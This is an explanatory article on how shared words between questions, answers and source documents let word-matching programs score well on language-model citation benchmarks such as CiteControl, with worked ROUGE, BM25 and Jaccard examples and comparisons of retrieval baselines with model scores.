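# Lexical overlap between answers, questions and source documents as a shortcut in attribution benchmarks

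## How citations are scored, and why shared words matter

An attribution benchmark gives a language model a question and a set of documents, then tests whether it can cite the documents that support its answer. Language models sometimes produce false or unfounded statements, called hallucinations, and a citation shows the reader where to check a claim. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers in the young field of generating text with evidence attached, 28 of them from 2023 and 96 from 2024. In 62% of the papers, the citation comes directly after the claim, as in a scholarly article. The unit of evidence is a whole document in 43% and a paragraph in 40%.

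A document that supports an answer usually shares some words with the answer or the question. If the other documents do not, a program that only counts shared words can cite correctly. A high score then does not show whether the model recognised support or only matched words. The share of a score that word matching could explain depends on how the benchmark computes the score and how its builders chose the documents.

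### One benchmark item

*Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) introduces a benchmark called CiteControl. In a typical item, the model reads about 20 numbered source documents and then a question. It must answer from the documents alone, usually in a single phrase, and cite by number every document a reader would need to verify the answer. In the paper's example, the question is when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. Document 2 gives Kinshasa as the capital, and document 4 reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. These two are the evidence documents, which the benchmark labels as necessary, and the rest are distractors. The ideal response is "28 March 2004" with citations to documents 2 and 4.

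Citation recall is the share of evidence documents that the model cites. Citation precision is the share of cited documents that are evidence. With 20 source documents, of which 2 and 4 are evidence, the two measures behave like this:

| Documents cited | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/2 = 1.00 |
| 4 only | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 3 and 4 | 1/2 = 0.50 | 1/2 = 0.50 |
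| 2, 4 and 7 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| all 20 | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/20 = 0.10 |

Recall alone would reward a model for citing everything. Some benchmarks therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is 0.80 for citing documents 2, 4 and 7. Buchmann and Gurevych instead limit the number of citations they count to one more than the number of evidence documents, so only the first three count here.

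If the model wrongly answers "1960", no combination of documents supports the answer, so low recall reflects a failure to answer more than a failure to cite. Filtered recall therefore counts only the questions that the model answered correctly. On MuSiQue, the part of CiteControl with chained questions on Wikipedia paragraphs, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 (December 2025) answered 68.6% of the questions correctly. Its recall was 80.2% over all questions and 87.0% over those it answered correctly. The drawback of filtering is that it removes the questions that were hardest for each model and leaves each model with a different set.

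### Support and cause

A citation in these benchmarks is a claim that a source supports a statement. The word "attribution" also covers claims about where an output came from, and *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates the two. Corroborative attribution finds a source whose content supports the statement, while contributive attribution finds a source that helped cause the output. The paper defines contributive attribution in terms of training data, comparing the model with one trained without that source.

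Their running example is the diameter of the moon, with the output "3,475 kilometers". An astronomy page that gives this figure corroborates the output whether or not the model ever saw the page, and would do the same for any other model with the same output. Testing whether a training document contributed means asking what the model would have answered without it. Under one of their tests, the document contributed if the answer would have been "At least 3,000 kilometers", which no longer implies the original figure, but not if it would have been "3,475,000 meters", which is the same length. Other researchers apply the idea to the prompt by removing documents from it and recording how the probability of the output changes.

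A correct citation does not show that the model took its answer from the document it cites. GPT-5.2 scored 36.0 out of 100 for answer quality on MuSiQue without any documents, against 75.8 with them, so it had evidently learned some of the answers in training. CiteControl still requires the model to cite the supporting documents in such cases, because the reader needs them.

Worledge and colleagues list several kinds of corroboration: exact match (the statement occurs word for word in the source), valid paraphrase, and textual entailment (the statement follows from the source). Exact match tests only the words. If the figure being checked is the moon's diameter, a page that gives 3,475 kilometers as the length of a railway would pass, and a page that gives the diameter in metres would fail. Most work on citation aims at entailment.

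### Labels and verifiers

Recall and precision as defined above depend on labels that record in advance which documents are evidence, so scoring only compares two lists. This works well for short answers that a program can check, provided the labels are complete. Buchmann, Liu and Gurevych (2024) point out in *Attribute or Abstain* that it can be too rigid for free-form answers. A model may give an answer that differs from the reference, cite a passage that supports it, and still score lower because the labels list another passage. In their benchmark of six long-document tasks, they compute F1 against labelled evidence when responses come from a fixed list of options. For open questions and summaries, they report the share of statements that a second model judges the cited passages to support.

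That second model is a verifier. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, used one in ALCE, an early benchmark for automatic scoring of citations. They split a response into sentences, join all the passages that a sentence cites into one text, and use the verifier to check whether the sentence follows from that text. The sentence gets a recall of 1 if it does and 0 otherwise. The response gets the average, so three supported sentences out of four give 0.75. This differs from the other quantity called recall, the share of labelled evidence documents cited. In ALCE, a sentence with one sufficient citation gets full recall even if annotators would have listed three relevant documents.

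ALCE computes precision citation by citation. Suppose a sentence cites passages 2, 4 and 5, which together support it. Passage 2 counts as irrelevant if it does not support the sentence on its own and passages 4 and 5 together do. If only passage 2 is irrelevant, precision is 2/3.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether they could game their own benchmark. They returned the top retrieved passage as the answer and cited that same passage, so the answer and its source had the maximum possible word overlap. The citation scores were almost perfect. Only ALCE's separate fluency measure revealed the problem, because the copied answer was unnaturally long. When they cut the answer to two sentences, it scored poorly on correctness.

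Newer verifiers are often general-purpose language models given written criteria. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight of them on 624 pairs of a claim and a cited web page. Each verifier judged whether the page was relevant to the claim and, separately, whether it supported the claim. One claim describes the Taylor series as a finite sum of terms used to approximate functions near a point, and cites an online calculus textbook. The citation passes on relevance because the textbook covers Taylor series, but fails on support because the textbook defines the series as an infinite sum. A page on this subject will contain most of the claim's words, and the support verdict depends on the one word that differs. Across the whole set, which the researchers had seeded with errors, 79.3% of the pairs passed on relevance and 18.4%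 on support. Verifiers also make mistakes and disagree with one another, so *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) ties its measure to gold labels, which are labels taken as correct.

### Ranking documents by words or by meaning

BM25 is a standard formula for ranking documents by the words they share with a query. It gives a document points for each query word it contains and adds them up:

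score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f(t, d) × (k₁ + 1) / [ f(t, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avg) ]

The sum runs over the words t of the query q. f(t, d) is the number of times t occurs in document d, |d| is the document's length and avg is the average length. IDF(t), the inverse document frequency, grows as fewer documents contain the word, so a match on "Kinshasa" adds far more to the score than a match on "the". The constant k₁ limits how much repetition raises the score. With k₁ = 1.5, the value that Buchmann and Gurevych used, a word in a document of average length adds 1.00 times its IDF if it occurs once, 1.43 times if it occurs twice and 2.17 times if it occurs ten times. The constant b (0.75 in their set-up) reduces the score for matches in long documents, which contain more words of every kind. BM25 ignores word order and meaning, so if the query contains "coup", a document gains no more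 from containing "putsch" than from containing "carpet".

A dense retriever turns the query and each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, and ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. A neural network trained on examples of queries and relevant documents produces the vectors, so a document about a putsch can rank high for a question about a coup. Dragon, the dense retriever in CiteControl, uses the dot product of the two vectors as the measure of similarity. A document can be similar in meaning to a claim without supporting it, as the textbook page on Taylor series is to the false claim that cites it. Texts that share many words also tend to have similar vectors, so a dense retriever may still succeed partly because of overlap.

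### Overlap as a shortcut

A shortcut is a cue that lets a model predict the right labels in a benchmark without the ability being tested. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a network trained to tell pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures of the same kind but dropped to guessing when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned the locations. Shape, location and the number of white pixels all predicted the label, so no test on similar pictures could show which of them the network used. Geirhos and colleagues therefore distinguish the shortcut opportunity, which lies in the data, from the rule a model follows.

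Researchers had found years earlier that shared words offered a shortcut in reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a passage. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) examined 12 datasets, including SQuAD, where each answer is a stretch of text from a Wikipedia passage. For each question, they counted how often its words occurred in each sentence of the passage, ignoring word endings and very common words. For 76.3% of SQuAD's questions, the answer was in the sentence with the highest count. The passages averaged about five sentences, so choosing a sentence at random would have found the answer about a fifth of the time. BiDAF, a neural network that is now long obsolete, reached an F1 (here, word agreement with the reference answer) of 80.6 on those questions and 66.4 on the rest.

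On a "hard" subset, BiDAF's F1 fell to 45.2, against 77.2 on all of SQuAD. Part of that drop comes from the selection, because the subset was also limited to questions on which BiDAF scored zero when given only the first two words. The researchers were therefore selecting questions that BiDAF did poorly on. QAngaroo, whose questions require chaining facts, differed from SQuAD in that the most similar sentence held the answer for only 4.2% of questions.

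Other work from the period supports the general finding, though the figures differ. In *NewsQA* (2016), people labelled samples of questions by hand and judged that matching words was enough to answer 39.8% of those from SQuAD and 32.7% of those on news articles. *Making Neural QA as Simple as Possible but not Simpler* (2017) used context and answer-type matching as the guideline for FastQA, a simple neural system that was competitive at the time.

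An attribution system chooses between documents rather than sentences, and it can match a document's words against the answer as well as the question.

- **Overlap is present.** The evidence documents share more words with the question or answer than the distractors do. Counting words settles this, with no model involved. In RepliQA, another part of CiteControl, the evidence document contains on average all of the answer's words and the other documents 18% of them. The construction guarantees it: Buchmann and Gurevych kept only questions whose answers appear verbatim in the text and chose a paragraph with the answer as evidence.
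- **Overlap is enough to score well.** This takes a baseline that does nothing except match words. BM25, with the question and the correct answer as its query, ranked RepliQA's evidence document in its top two for 98.5% of questions. GPT-5.2 had a recall of 99.5%.
- **The model uses overlap.** Neither of those results shows this. GPT-5.2 may have read all 20 paragraphs and judged which one supported its answer. To find out, a researcher has to change the shared words while keeping the support the same, and see whether the citations change.

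A model could also rely on shared words in a benchmark where doing so lowers its score, so a poor result for BM25 does not rule out that the model relies on them.

Overlap is not in itself a flaw in a benchmark. A news report that supports a statement about a coup in Kinshasa will very probably contain the words "coup" and "Kinshasa", and a benchmark without any repetition would test a task that few users have. Geirhos and colleagues make the same point about photographs, in which cows usually do stand on grass. When sources that share words with a statement also tend to support it, a system that matches words gives its users mostly correct citations with little computation.

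People can draw conclusions from a benchmark score that it doesn't support. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language-model benchmarks, uses the term "construct validity" for how well a score supports claims about the ability in question. A recall of 99.5% on RepliQA is good evidence that GPT-5.2 can find the paragraph that contains its answer word for word, but much weaker evidence that it would reject the textbook page for the false claim about Taylor series, or cite the document that names Kinshasa as the capital but never mentions the date of the coup.

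## Measuring overlap with evidence and with distractors

The usual measure of shared words is ROUGE-1 recall. Lin (2004) introduced it in *ROUGE* to compare automatic summaries with human-written ones. It is the share of words in the human summary that also occur in the automatic one. In an attribution benchmark, the question or the gold answer (the answer counted as correct) replaces the human summary, and a source document replaces the automatic one. *Extractive Summarization* (2017) scored whole documents this way to find the highest recall that a summary made of a document's own sentences could reach.

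### The formula and a worked example

For a short text x, which is either the question or the gold answer, and a document d:

ROUGE-1 recall(x, d) = Σ min[ f(w, x), f(w, d) ] / Σ f(w, x)

Both sums run over the distinct words w in the short text x. The count f(w, x) is the number of times w occurs in x, and f(w, d) is the number of times it occurs in the document d. Because the formula takes the minimum of the two counts, a repeated word can match only as many times as it occurs in the document. If a question contains "the" three times and a document contains it twice, two of the three count as matches.

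This example uses the coup question again, in the form "When was the coup in the capital of the DR Congo", with the gold answer "28 March 2004" and three one-sentence source documents.

| Document | Answer | Question | Question without function words |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, evidence: "Kinshasa is the capital of the DR Congo" | 0/3 | 6/11 | 3/4 |
| B, evidence: "A coup attempt took place in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004" | 3/3 | 2/11 | 1/4 |
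| Distractor: "The president of the DR Congo left the capital in 2006" | 0/3 | 8/11 | 3/4 |
| Overlap gap | +0.50 | −0.36 | −0.25 |

Document A matches "capital", "of", "DR", "Congo" and two of the question's three occurrences of "the". Document B matches only "coup" and "in". The distractor has the highest question score, although it contains nothing about a coup and three of its eight matches are "the". Removing function words (words like "the", "of" and "when", which carry grammar more than content) leaves only "coup", "capital", "DR" and "Congo" in the question. Document A and the distractor then tie, and document B, which has the date, still scores lowest.

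The overlap gap is the average score of the evidence documents minus the average score of the distractors. For the answer, the gap here is 0.50, since the evidence documents average 0.50 and the distractor scores 0. For the question, the gap is negative, so a program that chose documents by matching the question's words would do worse than chance on this item.

The question and the answer need separate scores. If they were joined into one text of 14 words, document A would score 6/14, document B 5/14 and the distractor 8/14. The longer question would hide that the answer alone picks out document B perfectly. Using the gold answer instead of a model's answer keeps the result the same whichever model is tested.

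### Overlap in CiteControl

Buchmann and Gurevych computed these scores for the four datasets in CiteControl and for QASPER, a set of questions about scientific articles that they used in further tests. They call evidence explicit if it contains the answer verbatim, and implicit if the reader needs it but it does not contain the answer. They used the overlap scores to check this division. In MuSiQue and in the two-step questions of NeoQA, the evidence documents form a chain in which hop 0 is the document with the final answer, hop −1 is the document one step before it, and so on. The gaps in this table are differences between their rounded figures.

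| Dataset and evidence | Answer: evidence | Answer: distractors | Answer: gap | Question: evidence | Question: distractors | Question: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 1.00 | 0.18 | +0.82 | 0.75 | 0.31 | +0.44 |
| BoolQ-M | 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.01 | 0.72 | 0.27 | +0.45 |
| MuSiQue, hop −3 | 0.07 | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.36 | 0.43 | −0.07 |
| MuSiQue, hop −2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.40 | 0.43 | −0.03 |
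| MuSiQue, hop −1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | +0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 | +0.03 |
| MuSiQue, hop 0 | 0.97 | 0.10 | +0.87 | 0.44 | 0.43 | +0.01 |
| NeoQA two-step, hop −1 | 0.48 | 0.43 | +0.05 | 0.71 | 0.50 | +0.21 |
| NeoQA two-step, hop 0 | 0.96 | 0.43 | +0.53 | 0.65 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| NeoQA time span | 0.17 | 0.14 | +0.03 | 0.67 | 0.54 | +0.13 |
| QASPER, yes/no | 0.01 | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.41 | 0.18 | +0.23 |
| QASPER, extractive | 0.85 | 0.14 | +0.71 | 0.44 | 0.20 | +0.24 |
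| QASPER, abstractive | 0.63 | 0.17 | +0.46 | 0.43 | 0.20 | +0.23 |

The original table labels the distractor columns "No Evi", which refers to documents that are not evidence for an answerable question, not to questions for which no evidence exists.

Overlap with the question helps identify evidence only if the distractors overlap less. Evidence documents contain 44% of the question's words both in QASPER's extractive questions and at hop 0 of MuSiQue. The distractors contain only 20% in QASPER, so shared words point to the evidence, but they contain 43% in MuSiQue, which makes shared words almost useless for telling evidence from distractors. Buchmann and Gurevych are right that question and evidence overlap consistently in all the datasets, but that doesn't show whether evidence overlaps with the question more than distractors do.

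### How the datasets produce these figures

For *RepLiQA*, Monteiro, Noël and colleagues (2024) paid writers to invent documents of about 970 words on imaginary people and events, so that no model could know the answers from training. Other workers wrote questions from an automatic summary of each document, and a third group answered them from the full text and marked the paragraph they had used. Buchmann and Gurevych's rule that answers must appear verbatim guarantees the answer score of 1.00, and they applied it to the marked paragraphs as well. Their test set has 2,087 of the 17,950 released questions, so the perfect overlap describes a small part of RepLiQA that was chosen for this property.

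One of Monteiro and colleagues' examples shows what the rule excludes. The answer is "The ransomware attack on Greenfield University". According to the document, on a certain date "the renowned Greenfield University fell victim to a coordinated ransomware attack". All six words of the answer occur in that sentence, so ROUGE-1 recall is 1.00, but the answer does not appear there verbatim. A score of 1.00 is therefore weaker evidence of copying than an exact phrase match.

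The question score is high for a different reason. Question writers had instructions to include identifying context, such as "Where was John Smith born?" instead of "Where was he born?". Such names bring the question closer to the evidence paragraph, but also to other paragraphs about John Smith. CiteControl takes its 19 distractors from the same document first and adds paragraphs from other documents if that one has too few. A 970-word document has only 11 or 12 paragraphs of average length, so close to half of the distractors in a typical question probably come from unrelated documents. The question gap would very likely be smaller if all distractors came from the same document.

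In BoolQ-M every answer is "yes" or "no". For a one-word answer, the average score is the share of documents that contain the word, so 0.03 means that about 3% of the evidence paragraphs happen to contain the answer. The answer gap of 0.01 is not evidence that the builders removed a shortcut, and the question gap of 0.45, the largest in the table, shows that one remains. Each question is about a particular entity that its own passage describes, while the distractors are 19 random paragraphs from other questions and are unlikely to mention that entity.

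The "M" in the name marks a modification to BoolQ, an existing dataset. Buchmann and Gurevych had a language model replace the entities in it with fictional ones, so that models could not answer from memory. The overlap hardly changed, because the model replaced each name in both the question and the passage. In an earlier version of CiteControl with the original passages, the question scores were 0.69 for evidence and 0.27 for distractors.

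Because BoolQ-M's distractors are random, their score of 0.27 is also a rough estimate of how many question words an unrelated paragraph contains by chance. MuSiQue's 0.43 is well above that, even though its paragraphs are slightly shorter. *MuSiQue* (2021) describes how the dataset's builders composed each question from two to four simpler ones, and found distractors by joining the simpler questions into one search query with the intermediate answers deleted. For the coup example, the query would be something like "What is the capital of the DR Congo? When was the coup in?", without "Kinshasa". The search returns paragraphs that share words with the question, which is why the question gap is close to zero. The builders also drew the distractors from paragraphs that answer other questions, to make them harder to recognise.

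However, the search query did not contain the final answer, so the distractors contain only 0.10 of the answer's words. The evidence at hop 0 contains 0.97 of them, because the builders had removed simple questions whose answer was missing from the paragraph. The answer gap is therefore 0.87, slightly larger than RepliQA's, while the question gap is 0.01. Earlier hops have no sizeable gap for either the answer or the question, which matters for questions that need several documents. The hop −3 figures are based on fewer questions than the others, since only 405 of the 2,417 questions in the evaluation set have four steps.

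NeoQA has the distractors with the most overlap. To build it, Glockner, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent timelines of ten connected news events. Each timeline has its own recurring people and organisations. The model then wrote several articles about each event, using different editorial styles and different selections of the event's facts. CiteControl gives each NeoQA question two articles with the necessary facts and 18 distractors from the same timeline. For example, one question concerns a journalist's doubts about an ethical certification programme. Other articles in that timeline can name the journalist or the programme without containing the fact that answers the question. Random articles from other timelines would share far fewer of these words.

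NeoQA's time-span questions ask how many days passed between two events. The answer, such as "28 days", is calculated, so the articles need not contain it, and answer scores are low for both evidence and distractors. Question scores are high because the questions describe both events at length.

The difference between 0.48 and 0.96 in NeoQA's two-step questions comes partly from how the steps were labeled. Buchmann and Gurevych had no labels for the order of the steps, so they labeled the evidence document with the higher ROUGE-1 score with the answer as hop 0. Sorting scores this way would produce a difference even if they were random. With two random numbers between 0 and 1, the higher would average 0.67 and the lower 0.33. The average of both evidence documents, 0.72, does not depend on the sorting and gives an answer gap of 0.29.

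QASPER's three types of question differ much more in answer overlap than in question overlap. Extractive answers consist of text from the article, abstractive answers are in the annotators' own words, and the rest are "yes" or "no". Buchmann and Gurevych describe QASPER's evidence labels as incomplete. Some of its supposed distractors may therefore support the answer, which would make the measured gaps between evidence and distractors too small.

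### Document length, word lists and stemming

Longer documents tend to get higher scores. Recall's denominator is the length of the question or answer, so extra text in a document can raise recall but never lower it. NeoQA's articles average 283 words and MuSiQue's paragraphs 82. Some of the overlap with NeoQA's distractors must come from this difference in length, and the table alone doesn't show how much comes from length and how much from the shared timeline. Scoring articles of the same length from other timelines would separate the two effects. If a benchmark's evidence documents are longer than its distractors, length alone can create a gap between their scores.

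Function words make up much of a typical question and add overlap that has nothing to do with its subject. *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021) includes a comparison that counts only nouns and numbers. It compares generated answers' overlap with their retrieved passages to their overlap with random passages, which again gives a chance level.

Removing a list of words before measuring overlap can also distort the score. The original ROUGE program had a list of about 600 words to remove. Google's *Python ROUGE Implementation*, the package that Buchmann and Gurevych used, omits the option to remove them, partly because the list contained numbers and the names of days and months. With "March" removed, the answer "28 March 2004" becomes "28 2004", and a distractor with the date 28 April 2004 scores 2/2 instead of 2/3. *Extractive Summarization* found that the original program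 kept numbers when it removed the listed words. The two accounts are compatible if the list has number words like "seven" but no digits. When answers are short and factual, it is worth printing the words that remain after removal and reading some of them.

Stemming cuts off word endings, so that "killed" matches "kill". *CiteBench* (2022), which introduces a benchmark for writing text about cited papers, reports that ROUGE-1 scores rose by about 3 points out of 100 after a switch of packages, mainly because one package applied stemming by default and the other did not. On the scale of the CiteControl table, that is 0.03, as large as the whole answer gap for NeoQA's time-span questions. Stemming also raises the scores of distractors, so it should change the gap less than the scores themselves. Even so, figures from different packages are not comparable, and *CiteBench* recommends reporting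 the package and its settings.

Packages also differ in how they divide text into words. *Extractive Summarization* found that ROUGE splits a number at a comma or decimal point, so "3,475 kilometers" becomes three words, one of which matches a document about 3 satellites. Google's package deletes characters outside the basic Latin set, including accented letters in European names. A Japanese text compared with itself therefore scores 0, according to the documentation of kurenai, a replacement for Google's package.

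These settings cannot make ROUGE-1 sensitive to meaning. Lin compares "police killed the gunman" with "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police". With stemming, ROUGE-1 recall is 4/4 for both, although the last sentence reverses who killed whom. Lin's ROUGE-L, which counts only words that appear in the same order, separates them (3/4 against 2/4 without stemming). ROUGE-1 also misses synonyms. *ROUGE 2.0* (Ganesan, 2018) gives the example of "display" and "screen", which count as a mismatch even when they mean the same thing. A low score therefore does not indicate that a document fails to support the answer. These limitations are appropriate for estimating what a word-matching program could achieve, however, because BM25 also ignores word order and synonyms.

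### ROUGE recall and Jaccard overlap

Some researchers report Jaccard overlap instead. It treats each text as a set of different words, and lecture slides from Princeton University place it beside a related measure called containment:

Jaccard(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

containment of A in B = |A ∩ B| / |A|

Jaccard similarity and containment both start from the number of distinct words that two sets share. Jaccard divides this by the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, and containment divides it by the number in the first set only. ROUGE-1 recall is containment with repeated words counted, so the two are equal when the answer has no repeated words.

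The answer "28 March 2004" and document B share 3 of their 11 different words, so their Jaccard overlap is 3/11 = 0.27, while ROUGE recall is 1.00. If the sentence were part of a paragraph with 100 different words, recall would still be 1.00 but Jaccard would fall to 0.03. A distractor that read only "The army mutinied in March" would have a Jaccard overlap of 1/7 = 0.14 from the one word "March", and rank above the paragraph with the full date. The documentation of *MinHash LSH Ensemble*, a search tool, explains that Jaccard penalises large sets even when they share just as many words as smaller ones.

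Long documents tend to score higher on ROUGE recall and lower on Jaccard. If evidence documents score higher than distractors on both, length probably doesn't explain the difference.

Jaccard figures also need to be compared with other Jaccard figures. On SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims, *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* reports an average of 0.064 between claims and passages that support them, and 0.055 between claims and passages that refute them. Values this low are normal when one text is much longer than the other, and do not mean that the passages share few of the claim's words. The small difference between the two averages is more informative. A refuting passage is about the same subject as the claim, so a program that matches words would cite it almost as readily as a supporting one. Benchmarks with refuting documents can report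 a separate gap for them, since an average over all distractors would mix them with documents on other subjects.

### Averages and ranks

A word-matching program cites the documents with the highest scores, so its success on a question depends on how the documents rank. The average gap between evidence and distractor scores may not reflect that ranking. Suppose a question has one evidence document with a score of 0.60, 18 distractors with 0.20 and one distractor with 0.80. The distractors average 0.23, so the gap is 0.37, but the program would cite the wrong document first. If the evidence scored 0.50 and every distractor 0.45, the gap would be only 0.05, but the program would cite the right document first. A benchmark full of questions like the second would have a small average gap even though word matching would find the evidence almost every time.

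The remedy is to rank the source documents within each question and report how often an evidence document comes first. For questions with two, three or four evidence documents, the equivalent is the share of those documents ranked in the top two, three or four, respectively. In the coup example, ranking by overlap with the answer puts document B first and leaves document A tied with the distractor at zero, while ranking by overlap with the question puts the distractor first.

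Ties are common with short answers. A three-word answer allows only four possible scores, and for a BoolQ-M question nearly all 20 documents score zero. If a program breaks ties by position, and the data file lists evidence before distractors, the evidence will seem to rank first even when it only ties with distractors. Shuffling the documents or splitting the credit avoids this. With split credit, an evidence document tied with three distractors for first place gets a quarter of the credit. Buchmann and Gurevych have published CiteControl's data under a licence that allows reuse, so other researchers can calculate these ranks for every question in it.

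## Comparing models with word-matching baselines

Researchers can compare models with word matching by running a retrieval baseline. They give a retriever the question and the gold answer as its query, treat its top-ranked documents as its citations, and compute citation recall as they would for a model. BM25 shows how well a system could score from shared words alone, while a dense retriever shows how well it could score from similarity in meaning, without any reasoning about whether a document supports the answer.

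### Setting up the comparison

Buchmann and Gurevych ran BM25 and Dragon on CiteControl and called them "oracle" baselines because the query contains the correct answer, which a language model has to work out. This makes the comparison unfair, and a model that scores below the retrievers may still be more useful to someone who doesn't know the answer. The retrievers' scores show how much of the benchmark a system could solve by matching if it already had the correct answer.

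A fair comparison would require the retriever to work from a generated answer. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) includes a baseline of this kind. Google's Gemma-12b-it answers the question, then BM25 and a small dense retriever search the documents for sentences that match the answer. If the generated answer is wrong, the retrievers are searching for evidence of a false claim.

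A baseline's score depends heavily on how many documents it may pick, so it is hard to interpret without that number. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests how well models back up clinical claims with quotations, BM25 finds the section from which a question was written for 63.5% of questions with three picks, 72.5% with five and 80.6% with ten. All but one of the language models tested beat BM25's five-pick score while returning fewer than five sections on average.

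On CiteControl, retrievers and models can both pick at most one document more than there are evidence documents. The expected recall of random picks is the number of picks divided by the number of source documents, which is 2/20, or 10%, for a question with one evidence document. The retrievers always use all their picks, but models often stop earlier. GPT-5.2 gave incomplete citations for about 30% of the MuSiQue questions it answered correctly (504 questions). On those questions it cited, on average, one document fewer than it needed, and 88.8% of the documents it cited were evidence. The retrievers had about two more picks than GPT-5.2 on these questions, so comparing recall favours them. Giving the retriever as many picks as the model used on each question would remove this advantage.

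Models and baselines also have to be compared on the same questions. Filtered recall covers only the questions that a model answered correctly, while the oracle baselines cover all of them. Buchmann and Gurevych also scored the retrievers separately for each of six models, using only the questions that model had answered correctly. BM25's recall on NeoQA was between 71.8% and 77.0%, depending on the model, compared with 70.8% on all questions. Questions that models answer correctly seem to be somewhat easier for retrievers too.

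### Separate runs for the question and the answer

Running the baseline once, with both the question and the answer in the query, cannot show which of them led to the evidence. It is better to run it three times, with the question alone, the answer alone and both together.

BM25 doesn't need the third run, because a document's score for the joint query is the sum of its scores for the question and the answer. A long question can therefore outweigh a short answer, as it can with ROUGE. A dense retriever encodes the whole query at once, so its scores don't add up this way and it needs all three runs.

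The question-only run measures how well the subject of the question identifies the evidence. It doesn't require the answer, so it is close to an ordinary search. The BM25 test in *Verifiable by Construction* was question-only. If the score is high, a model could cite the right document without checking what that document implies about the answer.

The answer-only run measures how well the words of the answer identify the evidence. If the score is high, a model that has found the answer could finish the task with a text search. On BoolQ-M this run should do little better than chance, since the evidence rarely contains the answer word, "yes" or "no". If the software removes common words, it may drop "no" and leave an empty query.

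On MuSiQue, the answer-only run should find the document with the final answer and little else. For a two-step question, that is one of the two evidence documents. The two remaining picks would include the other by chance with probability 2/19, so expected recall would be (1 + 2/19) / 2, or about 55%. Recall well above that would mean that the first-step document also shares words with the answer.

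### Scores on CiteControl

Buchmann and Gurevych report results only for the joint query. The table gives recall in per cent for their two retrievers and filtered recall for two of their 18 models, GPT-5.2 and the very small Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta released in September 2024. The column for random picks is calculated from the number of documents.

| Dataset | Random picks | BM25 | Dragon | Llama-3.2-1B | GPT-5.2 |
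|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepliQA | 10 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 41.4 | 100 |
| BoolQ-M | 10 | 68.3 | 100 | 44.6 | 100 |
| MuSiQue | 15 to 25 | 48.7 | 70.4 | 14.1 | 87.0 |
| NeoQA | about 15 | 70.8 | 68.0 | 8.6 | 93.8 |

Word matching could account for almost all of GPT-5.2's score on RepliQA. The word-matching baseline is only 1.5 points below the maximum score, and most of the larger models score above the baseline or just below it. RepliQA can still be used to identify models that fail at the basic task, such as Llama-3.2-1B, which answered 63.1% of the questions correctly but cited the right paragraph for fewer than half of those.

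That failure probably comes more from writing citations than from finding the text. Buchmann and Gurevych also ranked the documents by the model's attention values, the weights that determine how much each earlier word contributes while the model processes its answer. Ranking by a plain average of these weights raised Llama-3.2-1B's recall on RepliQA from 41.4% to 99.8%. A score below the baseline can therefore come from trouble with the output format, which is worth ruling out before concluding that a model cannot match words.

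Models can outscore the baselines by much more on MuSiQue. GPT-5.2's filtered recall is 38 points above BM25's and 17 above Dragon's, and even its unfiltered recall is 10 points above Dragon's. Thirteen of the 18 models have a lower filtered recall than Dragon, including Llama-3.3-70B (49.1%). Dragon has access to the answer and gets extra picks, so this is weak evidence that a retriever would cite better than those models in practice, but it is good evidence that a model can score about 70% on MuSiQue without reasoning through the chain of documents.

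NeoQA is the only one of the four datasets on which BM25 does better than Dragon. A likely reason is that all 20 articles come from the same fictional timeline, so their vectors are similar, while exact names and details still differ. GPT-5.2 scores 23 points above BM25. Llama-3.2-1B scores below random picks, partly because it cited fewer documents than it was allowed. It answered 19.1% of the questions correctly, and guessing among the six options would give 16.7%, so most of the answers that passed its filter were probably lucky guesses, for which good citations could not be expected.

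### Implicit evidence in BoolQ-M

Buchmann and Gurevych argue that implicit evidence, which does not contain the answer verbatim, does not by itself entail citation failure, because most models have a filtered recall close to 100% on BoolQ-M. Taken literally, this is right, since one dataset with implicit evidence and nearly perfect citations is enough to establish it.

The data do not justify concluding that models recognise support when the answer's words are missing. As the overlap scores showed, BoolQ-M's questions share far more words with their evidence than with the random distractors, which are unlikely to mention the same entity. Dragon, which measures similarity and does not reason, finds the right paragraph every time. A model could do the same by looking for the paragraph on the question's subject, without working out whether that paragraph implies "yes" or "no".

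The published scores offer a check on this reading. If citing depended on judging support, citations should get worse when a model draws the wrong conclusion. Recall on wrongly answered questions follows from the other figures:

recall on wrong answers = (recall on all − share correct × filtered recall) / (1 − share correct)

Llama-3.2-3B answered 70.8% of the BoolQ-M questions correctly. Its recall was 98.5% on all questions and 98.6% on those it answered correctly, which implies about 98.3% on those it answered wrongly. GPT-5.2 answered 9.4% of the questions (roughly 200) wrongly but cited the right paragraph for practically all of them. On MuSiQue, by contrast, GPT-5.2's recall falls from 87.0% on correct answers to about 65% on wrong ones. Phi-4-Mini's recall also falls on BoolQ-M, from 97.6% on correct answers to about 85% on wrong ones.

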